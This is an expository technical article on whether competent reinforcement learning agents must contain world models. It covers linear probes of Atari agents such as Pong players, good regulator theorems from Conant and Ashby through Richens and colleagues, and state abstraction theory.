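# High-performing reinforcement learning agents with weakly decodable environment state

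## The claim that competent agents model their world, and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and reinforcing behavior that earns reward. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) examined such an agent with a perfect score at the video game Pong and found that its internal features revealed the game's variables no better than an untrained network's features did.

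The often repeated "good regulator" claim holds that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of that system, or be one. If this is right, a program that never misses the ball in Pong must represent the ball's position internally, and it is odd that agents can perform well when the state of their environment is only weakly decodable from them. The claim goes back to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), where a "regulator" is anything that holds a system to good outcomes. The paper's theorem is narrower than its title, since it covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and readers still dispute how much of the title it supports.

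Conant and Ashby wanted the result partly for the study of the brain. If a successful regulator had to be a model, physiologists would know what to look for there. The same reasoning applies to artificial agents. If the claim holds, a capable agent's knowledge of its surroundings is somewhere inside it, and researchers can look for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, connect this to safety, because several proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate predictive model of the environment, and the agent may be the best source of one in domains that humans cannot model themselves. If the claim fails, a capable agent might have no such model, only a set of reactions that happens to work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for something close to this in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour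 is possible without internal representations of it.

### The vocabulary, with Pong as the example

In the version of Pong that researchers use, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. At each step the agent picks one of six actions. It receives a reward of 1 when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and −1 when the ball gets past its own. The return is the sum of these rewards over a game. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the best possible return is 21.

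The environment state consists of the variables that, together with the agent's action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. In Pong, these include the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, which in Pong is an image of the screen. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on what the agent has received so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how these interact using three distributions. The next state follows p(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state and a is the action; the observation follows p(o | s); and the action follows π(a | h), where h is the history of observations and actions up to that point.

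A task is partially observed when one observation does not determine the state. Pong is partially observed when the network's input is a single frame, because the frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) uses the game as an example for this reason. A common remedy is to feed the network the last four frames together.

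An agent that faces such a task can do no better than to hold a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the first frame shows the ball in mid-court. A sensible belief gives some weight to the ball's travelling left and some to its travelling right, and the next frame removes most of the doubt. The exact rule for revising a belief b after action a and new observation o is

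b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The calculation moves every state the agent thought possible forward by one step, then weights each resulting state by how likely the agent's current observation is in that state. This requires the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), so exact beliefs take a lot of computation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that for large problems nobody can compute or even store exact beliefs in full, though an approximate belief is often fairly close to the true one.

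Most agents discussed here are neural networks, which do not store these quantities as labeled variables. The part of the network called the encoder turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features. In the agent that Anand and colleagues examined, a single linear layer turns the features into action probabilities. The dispute is over what else one can recover from the features.

### Training and scoring a probe

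Researchers usually test this claim with linear probes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares these probes to thermometers because each takes a reading at one place in a network without changing the network.

To build a probe, researchers freeze the trained network and run the game. For each frame, they record the network's activations (the numbers its layers produce) and the true value of the variable they care about. For Atari games, the true values come from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues used commented copies of the original program code to find which byte holds each variable, such as the ball's horizontal position. For Pong they could label six variables, which did not include the ball's velocity: the ball's two coordinates, the position of each paddle and the two scores.

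If h is the list of features for one frame, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each value the variable could take. Each variable is a byte, so each probe is a classifier with 256 possible answers. Only the weights W and b change during fitting. Because the probe is linear, fitting it is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Anand and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each variable on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop, and scored the result on another 10,000. They removed duplicates between the training and test frames so that a probe couldn't score well by memorising its training frames. They also dropped any variable that hardly varied.

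The obvious score is accuracy, the share of test frames on which the probe is correct, but a useless probe can have high accuracy. If the ball is in the right half of the court in 80% of frames, a probe that always answers "right" has an accuracy of 0.8, though it has learned nothing about where the ball is in any particular frame. The F1 score is less prone to this problem. For each possible answer, it combines precision P (of the frames given that answer, the share where it is correct) with recall R (of the frames where that answer is correct, the share given it) as 2PR / (P + R). The probe's F1 is 0.89 for "right" and zero for "left", an average of 0.44. On real frames from random play in Pong, always guessing the most common value gives an accuracy of 0.20 but an F1 of only 0.10.

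When the variable is continuous, researchers often fit a regression instead and report R². A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that returns 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Three comparisons are the most useful for answering this.

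- A majority-class guess, which ignores the features altogether, sets the floor. A probe that does no better has extracted nothing.
- An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much comes free. This is often a lot. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through random layers cut a linear classifier's error from 8% to 2%. Credit for training begins only above this level.
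- A fully supervised network, in which encoder and probe learn together from the true labels, gives an approximate ceiling. If even this network cannot recover the ball's position, a low score elsewhere may reflect the images or the labels and not the agent.

A variable is weakly decodable when a probe recovers it poorly compared with a stated reference point. One common reference point is a self-supervised encoder, which learns by predicting or matching parts of its input, without rewards or labels.

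In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shows how much a comparison with raw pixels can change the interpretation of a probe's score. Zhang probed two networks that learn to predict upcoming frames of Atari games. In Breakout, a game of bat, ball and bricks, the probes recovered the bat's position almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99. But a probe on the raw pixels did just as well, so this score is no evidence that the networks had learned to extract it. The lower scores for the ball's horizontal position, 0.85 and 0.81, are more informative because the raw pixels gave −1.31. In Pong, both networks reached at least 0.95 for the ball, so a network can represent the ball's position in that game in a form that a linear probe can read.

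Conversely, a probe may succeed through its own learning capacity. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by giving the probe arbitrary labels as well as real ones. On one grammatical task, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with arbitrary ones, so a good part of its success could have been memorisation. Low scores also call for caution. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe failed where it was applied.

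### Three things an agent might have

"The agent models its world" can mean at least three things, and a probe bears on them very unequally.

The claim that an agent models its world can mean that it has a state representation, something inside it that stands for the current state of its environment. In Pong, that would be activations from which one can work out where the ball and paddles are. A probe for the ball's position tests for such a representation.

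A world model is more than a representation of the current state. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, accurate to within some stated error. For Pong, it would give the probability of each possible next arrangement of ball and paddles, given any current arrangement and any of the six actions. This is enough to simulate the game and plan, which a state representation alone does not allow. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) points out that a network's internal state can contain a variable and still update it incorrectly from one step to the next. A poor probe score for the ball's position is therefore evidence against a world model only if an agent that grasps the game's dynamics would also keep the current position in the probed layer, in a form the probe can read. That assumption is plausible, but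 it needs an argument.

In its weakest sense, the claim is partly about the observer, who can often describe a system as if its behaviour rested on a model, whatever is going on inside. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) formalises this. The observer assigns to each internal state of the agent a set of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible, and the sets must change consistently as the agent acts and senses. Virgo and colleagues prove that such an assignment exists for every agent that can keep its environment within acceptable bounds. One also exists for a doorstop, but they call this model trivial because a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme they put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to older theorems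 that infer beliefs from choices. They point out that one could fit a world model to a policy that acts purely at random, and nobody would conclude that acting at random requires knowledge. No probe result can contradict a claim of this kind, because it doesn't specify what the activations contain.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and adopts a broad definition that includes learned representations of structure, state or dynamics. A network that only represents the ball's position could qualify under that definition but would not under the one in Richens and colleagues. Some of the disagreement about whether agents have world models is about which definition to use.

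### What a counterexample needs

A poor probe score counts against the claim that competent agents model their world only if the agent meets three conditions, each of which is easy to miss.

1. The agent performs well. Anand and colleagues also probed an agent for the game Montezuma's Revenge whose average reward was zero, and weak features in an agent that cannot play are no surprise to anyone.
2. The variable matters to performance. A Pong agent whose features leave out the current score has lost nothing, because the score does not help it return the ball.
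3. The information is missing from the whole agent, and not just from the part someone probed. Vakalis describes a network with two internal stores in which the task can run entirely off one of them while the other fills up with an irrelevant distractor, so that a probe on the second store alone would miss what the network was using.

The third is the hardest to establish. Vakalis uses the term "decode null" for a probe's failure to find information, to distinguish it from a demonstration that the information is absent.

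The agent must also satisfy the hypotheses of the claim being tested. The theorem in Richens and colleagues concerns agents that accept many different goals, including goals with several stages, and come reasonably close to the best achievable success on them in a fully observed environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions but still concerns agents with a range of goals. An agent trained only to win at Pong has a single goal, so probing its features cannot test the theorem. The everyday form of the good regulator claim has no such restrictions, and a single agent that met all three conditions would refute it.

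## What the theorems prove about competent agents

The popular version of the good regulator claim is stronger than any of its proofs. Each proof covers a particular kind of agent. One defines a model as a rule that connects states to actions, while others define it as a belief about the current state or a full set of transition probabilities. Only some of the proofs imply anything about what a probe can decode.

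### One action for each state

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system takes a state S at random, with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight and the gun's mechanics, the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

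Conant and Ashby considered several ways to score a regulator, such as whether the outcome always falls within a set of good outcomes. They settled on entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator is one with the lowest possible entropy. This criterion works even for outcomes that one can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. It also has the odd consequence that a regulator can be perfect by reliably producing a disaster.

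The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some system state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. It may still choose among them at random, but Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h. This function is what makes the regulator a "model" of the system.

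The trouble is that h can be constant. Consider a greenhouse whose roof can be open or closed.

| | Dry day | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof closed | plants dry | plants dry | plants dry |
| Roof open | plants dry | plants wet | plants frozen |

If the three kinds of weather are equally common, a roof that is always open gives three equally common outcomes, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Two simple regulators reduce the entropy to zero. One opens the roof on dry days and closes it otherwise, while the other always keeps it closed. Both take one action per state, so both count as models of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, even though only the first responds to the weather. A regulator that tosses a coin on dry days to decide whether to open the roof keeps the plants just as dry, but it doesn't count as a model, only because its action on those days is random.

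Conant and Ashby concluded that their theorem makes modelling compulsory for anyone who designs a regulator. The nailed-up roof is a counterexample to that reading. Richens and Everitt (2024) write in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that "some imagination is needed" to get from the theorem to the lesson people usually draw from it. Richens and colleagues also do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, since it could choose the same action everywhere.

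A second gap matters more for neural networks. The proof describes a regulator by p(R | S), the probability of each action given the true state. It therefore assumes that the regulator can respond to the state directly, and leaves out how the regulator might infer the state from a screen or a sensor, which is where an internal representation would be useful. For Pong, the result means that the simplest perfect player always makes the same choice in the same situation. A network could do this even if no probe could decode the ball's position from its features.

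### Many goals and a limited memory

In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator does not see S, only some data X that bear on it. The most it can learn about S from the data is a belief, P(S | X). If two sets of data support the same belief, the same action is best for both, so an optimal regulator can behave exactly like one that works out the belief and then discards the data. This is still a statement about behaviour, because the regulator might choose the same actions without working out the belief.

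The second change splits the regulator's decision into two rounds. In the first, the regulator sees X and stores something about it in a memory, M. In the second, it can no longer see X, and a new signal, Y, indicates which of many games it has to play. It must choose its action using only M and Y.

Suppose the games are varied enough that any two different beliefs have different best actions in at least one game. Then M must differ whenever the belief differs, or the regulator would act wrongly in that game. If M also holds as little information as it can, it must be the same whenever the belief is the same, because keeping the two cases apart would take memory the regulator doesn't need. The contents of M therefore match the possible beliefs one for one, so it makes sense to call M a model of the system's state.

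An agent might watch a few frames of Pong before the screen goes blank, and then be told to return the ball, to miss it on purpose, or to bring its paddle level with the opponent's. To be ready for all three instructions, it has to remember both the ball's motion and the opponent's position. If it is only ever told to return the ball, it can forget the opponent's paddle once the ball is on its way. The argument gives no reason to expect an agent with one fixed task to hold a full belief about the state, although even one task may require it to keep some distinctions between states.

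*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an essay written in reply to Wentworth, argues that an agent that maximises a single measure of success needs to model only that measure. The essay's example is the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation. An agent that knows this total for each available action can take the action with the highest one, without predicting what the next screen will look like. Many "model-free" reinforcement learning methods work this way, and according to the essay, their success is consistent with the regulator theorems.

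The same essay makes a similar observation about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. Under certain conditions, a controller that drives its tracking error to zero must contain a model of the signal it has to follow. That signal may be much simpler than the system the controller acts on.

Wentworth's result is the closest of these theorems to a prediction that a probe could test, because it concerns what a memory contains. However, it requires an optimal regulator, and the one-for-one match between memory and beliefs depends on the memory being as small as possible. A larger memory would still have to distinguish every pair of beliefs, but it could also hold much other information. The result also allows any encoding that keeps different beliefs distinct, including one that a linear probe cannot read.

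### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues go the other way, with a theorem that covers every successful regulator but asks much less of a model.

The agent and environment are both deterministic machines that change state in steps. The observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a smaller, non-empty set of combinations that the pair never leaves once it is there. Virgo and colleagues call this smaller set a regulating set.

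Take a thermostat with one switch. While the switch is on, the room warms by one degree per step, and while it is off, the room cools by one degree. The switch goes off when the thermostat reads 22 degrees and on when it reads 20. If the room is at 20 degrees with the switch on, the temperature runs through 21, 22, 21 and 20, and then the cycle starts again. The pair only ever visits four combinations, which form a regulating set:

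- on, with the room at 20 or 21
- off, with the room at 22 or 21

Interpreting the thermostat as having beliefs means reading this list from left to right. When the switch is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees. When it is off, it "believes" 21 or 22. The interpretation is valid only if these beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Starting from "20 or 21", one step of heating gives "21 or 22", and a reading of 22 leaves only 22. The switch then goes off, and the belief for "off" includes 22, as it should, but also 21, which the reading has just ruled out. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget things, as long as it never excludes the truth.

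The central step of their proof is that the pair never leaves a set of combinations exactly when the beliefs read off from that set update consistently. The beliefs therefore exist whenever the agent succeeds. They also depend partly on the observer's choice, because a different good set, or a different regulating set within the same good set, gives the same thermostat different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues deny that the system alone determines which beliefs are correct.

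The thermostat shows why no probe can refute the result. Suppose a researcher tried to predict the room's exact temperature from the switch and did badly. The observer could correctly reply that the thermostat's beliefs are vague, since "on" does not separate 20 from 21. If the agent's internal state revealed nothing, the observer could still attribute a trivial model to it, like the doorstop's. Virgo and colleagues allow such models deliberately. Artificial life, a field that builds simple simulated and robotic creatures, has produced many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model, and they wanted a theorem that could include these agents. A weak probe result can at most suggest that the agent's model is close to trivial.

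### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more substantive result about agents that can pursue many goals. A basic goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of states, possibly while taking a particular action. The agent must do so immediately, at the next time step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of basic goals to achieve in order, or several such sequences joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

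An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance of success. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must succeed at least 48% of the time. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent's policy must be deterministic.

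Under these conditions, Theorem 1 guarantees that one can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound at depth 50 is √(0.5 / 47.04), or about 0.10, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. At depth 2 the bound is about 0.72, which is nearly useless because any number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same bound of 0.10 at a depth of about 470.

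The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, the error bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how likely rare events are.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely action a in state s is to lead to state s′. The researcher sets a goal that involves returning to s several times, taking action a on each visit and counting the visits on which s′ follows. With ten visits, the agent may satisfy either of two conditions:

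- take action a first, and then see s′ follow on at most k of the ten visits
- take some other action b first, and then see s′ follow on more than k of them

The agent's first action shows which condition it is pursuing. Because every state is reachable, a good agent can always get back to s, so its chance of success depends only on the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true probability is 0.7, "at most 6" has a chance of 35% and "more than 6" a chance of 65%, so an optimal agent starts with b. At k = 7 the chances are 62% and 38%, so it starts with a. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, and more visits would give a finer one.

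An imperfect agent may switch at a different point, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.04, the agent can never pursue a condition with less than about a 49% chance. With δ = 0.9, it may pursue one with a chance as low as 9%, so P can be estimated less precisely from its choices.

#### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all concern the next step, such as "be in one of these three states after your next action". Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

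If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so whatever the agent does is consistent with any value of the probability. An immediate goal only requires the agent to compare the effects of one action with those of another, whereas the goals in Theorem 1 involve many visits, so a researcher can vary k and find where P falls on a scale. A myopic agent does need to know which action is best for each target. This ranking is knowledge about the environment, but it isn't enough to simulate it.

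#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. They used simpler goals than in the proof, where the agent essentially chose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

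With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000 steps. For agents with 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

The experiment is good evidence that the method is robust, but poor evidence that agents develop world models unprompted, because its agents were model-based. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to calculate which actions to take, so the experiment recovered a model that the researchers had built in. Testing agents that had learned from reward alone would give better evidence of whether training produces such a model by itself.

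#### What "contain" means here

The model in Theorem 1 comes from the policy, and the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, just as a planning network would. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it.

They also argue that the activations of a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because a network's policy is a function of its activations. This is right for the activations that the network would produce across all the goals in the proof. But it doesn't follow that the activations on a single frame, while the agent pursues a single goal, contain any transition probabilities, and an ordinary probe takes only these single-frame activations as input.

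Conversely, an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it. It would fail the theorem's test of competence, and the procedure might recover nothing from its choices, even though a probe of its activations could still find the model.

### Random policies and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes drops the requirements that the agent be deterministic and see the whole state.

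If the agent can act randomly, the estimates are less accurate and δ must be below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could choose its first action by coin toss for every either-or goal, and nothing could then be inferred from its choices. When δ is below ½, the researcher looks for the point where the agent's preference shifts from one action to the other. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, goals with 25 visits (a depth of 51) give an error of at most 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent.

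Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. In the original proof, "at most k of n visits" stands for a very long list of alternatives, one for each possible order of successes. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives, r successes in a row or m failures in a row. An agent that is indifferent between one success and three failures in a row treats P as equal to (1 − P)³, which makes P about 0.32. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n bound in Theorem 1. The theorem's assumption is also easier to satisfy, because the agent only has to handle these simple goals rather than every goal of the same depth.

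The bound for random policies also holds under partial observation, even when the agent observes nothing useful about the state. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains why it happens.

The goals refer to true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them, so the agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out. After its first action, it can do no better than move at random. Sooner or later it will reach state s and take action a, and what happens next depends only on P. The agent's only real decision is its first action, for which it has to know whether "at most k" or "more than k" is more likely to succeed.

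The result therefore depends on how the goals are stated. If they refer to observations and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal even if it encodes nothing about the underlying environment. The result also depends on the agent having unlimited time, because wandering is slow. Cifuentes notes that penalizing delay might make the theorem false.

On the goals used in this proof, an agent can choose its first action correctly and then ignore everything it observes. Its choices reveal a world model in the sense of Theorem 1, even though it doesn't need to track the current state. A probe for the current state could therefore fail completely on these goals without contradicting the theorem. Randomness can even help when observations are poor, and Cifuentes gives a small example in which a random policy reaches a state that no fixed memoryless policy can.

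### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment when its goal stays the same. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing which variables influence which and the probabilities involved. Each change, or shift, is an intervention on one or more variables, such as moving an object or adding noise to a measurement. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must choose well without further training.

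Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To assess them correctly, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all shifts of this kind, one can work out the causal model from its choices. The model includes every variable that influences the agent's success, even those the agent cannot observe. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, where some influence happens to have no effect on expected success. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. As with the either-or goals, the proof relies on the points where the agent switches decisions. It finds them by mixing shifts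 in different proportions until a different decision becomes best.

Telling the agent about the shift makes the result stronger. An agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, by ignoring the information, so the harder task, in which the agent isn't told, requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

This theorem requires more than Theorem 1 does. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change at the same moment, with the same transition probabilities whichever one influences the other. An agent can achieve any goal in that environment without knowing the direction of influence, but it needs to know the direction if someone may intervene on one of the variables.

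The main restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the part of the environment that its success depends on. Classifying an image meets this condition because the label does not change the picture. Moving a paddle violates it, and Richens and Everitt state that their theorems exclude ordinary Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. They expected that others could lift the restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment. The theorem still requires robustness, so it does not imply that an agent has learned a causal model if that agent goes wrong when a familiar cue changes.

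### An agent trained on one game's score

Most of the agents that researchers have probed learned to maximise the score in a single game. Some of the theorems apply to such an agent much more than others do.

| Result | Does it cover an agent trained on one game's score? | Does it constrain the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Only loosely, and only if the agent is optimal | No, only which action goes with which state |
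| Wentworth's repair | No, it needs many games | Yes, the contents of a limited memory |
| Virgo and colleagues | Yes, if it succeeds and the system is deterministic | No, the observer supplies the beliefs |
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 1 | No, it needs many goals with several stages | Only across many goals taken together |
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 2 | No, it concerns many immediate goals | No |
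| Cifuentes | No, it needs many goals | Only across many goals taken together |
| Richens and Everitt | No, it needs many shifts | Only across many shifts taken together |

Conant and Ashby's result applies "loosely" because their proof holds the probabilities of the system's states fixed, whereas a Pong player's movements affect where the ball goes next. If one treated each return of the ball as a separate act of regulation, the theorem would imply that the simplest optimal player always makes the same movement in the same situation.

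Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues does not apply to the Pong agent, because the agent has only one goal. Pong also does not quite fit the theorem's assumptions about the environment, since the score never goes down during a game and the agent can return to earlier states only if a new game begins. Theorem 2 does not show that the agent can do without a world model, because it concerns myopic agents, and winning at Pong takes a long series of well-timed actions.

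A more basic obstacle to applying these results is that an agent trained on one score has no input for a goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that the theorems about many goals and many shifts treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and recover the model by trying different inputs. A researcher can show a single-score agent different screens, but cannot ask it to choose between "at most six" and "more than six".

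A failed probe could challenge Wentworth's result more directly than the others. The test would need an agent that plays many different games close to optimally after its observations have passed through a narrow memory, and a probe flexible enough to read whatever code the memory uses. A linear probe on the features of a single-game Atari agent meets neither requirement.

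## How much of the state a single task requires

The theorems require little of an agent with only one goal. The theory of state abstraction specifies exactly how little such an agent can represent and still act perfectly. A state abstraction sorts states into classes, and an agent that uses it cannot distinguish states in the same class. Putting two states in the same class does no harm if they do not differ in anything the agent needs to know.

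### Four conditions for merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the possible conditions from finest to coarsest. Most of them use the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. States s₁ and s₂ can share a class if they have:

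- the same rewards and transitions: for every action, both states give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each class
- the same optimal action values: Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a
- the same best action and value: some action a\* is optimal in both, and Q\*(s₁, a\*) = Q\*(s₂, a\*)
- the same best action: some action is optimal in every state of the class, whatever it is worth there

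Li and colleagues also define a condition that falls between the first two in this list and preserves the action values of every policy, not just the optimal one.

Even the finest condition doesn't require the whole state. The condition compares the probabilities of reaching merged classes, not individual states, as *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) consider environments in which part of the state is noise that changes by itself and never affects the reward, such as a video playing in the background. An encoder can drop all this noise and still satisfy the condition.

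### A version of Pong with eight states

Suppose the ball is either above or below the paddle, and the agent can only move up or down. Each rally starts with one of four kinds of ball, and all eight combinations of position and kind are equally likely. A rally ends when the agent returns or misses the ball, and a point counts the same no matter when it comes.

| Ball | Moving toward it | Moving away from it | Q\* (toward, away) |
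|---|---|---|---|
| Close | returns it for 1 point | misses | 1, 0 |
| Distant | leaves it close, on the same side | puts it out of reach | 1, 0 |
| Slow | returns it for 1 point | returns it half the time for 1 point | 1, ½ |
| Bonus | returns it for 2 points | misses | 2, 0 |

States on opposite sides never merge, because they need opposite actions. On each side, the four conditions merge the following kinds of ball:

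| Merged states share | Kinds of ball that merge | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | none | 8 |
| Optimal action values | close and distant | 6 |
| Best action and its value | close, distant and slow | 4 |
| Best action | all four | 2 |

Close and distant balls have the same action values, although the reward comes immediately for a close ball and a step later for a distant one. A slow ball differs from a close one only in the penalty for a mistake, and a bonus ball differs only in the reward for success. If the background also changed colour at random, there would be 16 states, but the number of classes in each row would stay the same.

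An optimal agent could therefore have an encoder with only two outputs, one for "above" and one for "below". It would average 1.25 points per rally, the maximum for any agent. A probe could read the ball's side from the encoder's output without error, but on the opening frame even the best possible probe could identify the kind of ball only a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing.

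An agent trained on one reward needs to keep only the distinctions that change its action. It may keep many more, since even an untrained network passes on much of its input, but good performance doesn't depend on them.

The two-output agent is not a counterexample to the claim that competent agents model their world, because the missing variable, the kind of ball, affects how many points the agent wins but not what it should do. A counterexample requires a missing variable that matters to performance. Under the exact definition from state abstraction, a variable matters if ignoring it would merge states that have no best action in common.

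Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable "policy irrelevant" if an optimal agent can ignore it. They point out that if a state contains two copies of the same information, the agent can ignore either copy but not both. A failed probe for one copy would therefore be weak evidence that the agent lacks the information.

A variable can also matter in some states and not in others. Jong and Stone use a game in which a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to one of four destinations. The passenger is still waiting in 400 of the game's 500 states. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, so an optimal agent needs to distinguish at most 200 classes of state. A probe for the destination could therefore do badly on most frames even when the agent acts optimally.

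The variables that a researcher can label are also not necessarily the ones that the task requires. Anand and colleagues probed for the positions of the ball and paddles on the screen. The ball's height relative to the agent's own paddle is more useful for choosing between up and down, and an agent could encode this difference while leaving the ball's height on the screen hard to recover. Real Pong does require more information than the eight-state version, because an agent may have to start moving early to reach a fast ball.

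Exact merging is also stricter than most agents need. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that it does not reduce the number of states when no two are alike. They study merging nearly equivalent states, which reduces the agent's reward by a limited amount. An agent that performs well without being optimal may therefore ignore even some distinctions that affect its best action.

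### Abstractions that support acting but not learning

An agent may fail to learn the optimal policy from an abstraction that is detailed enough to represent it. Jong and Stone show this with a four-state example. In the starting state, one action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 3, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The first action is therefore better, with a total of 3 rather than 2. The two later states share the same best action, so the coarsest condition allows an agent to merge them. Both starting actions then seem to lead to the same state, so the agent prefers the one with the immediate reward and ends up with 2 instead of 3.

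*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises when states can safely be merged. If merged states share at least their best action and its value, planning with them still finds an optimal policy. Q-learning, a common method that estimates action values from experience, also works if merged states share all their optimal action values. If they share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy, but the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. If they share only the best action, both planning and Q-learning can fail, though methods that search directly for a good policy may still work.

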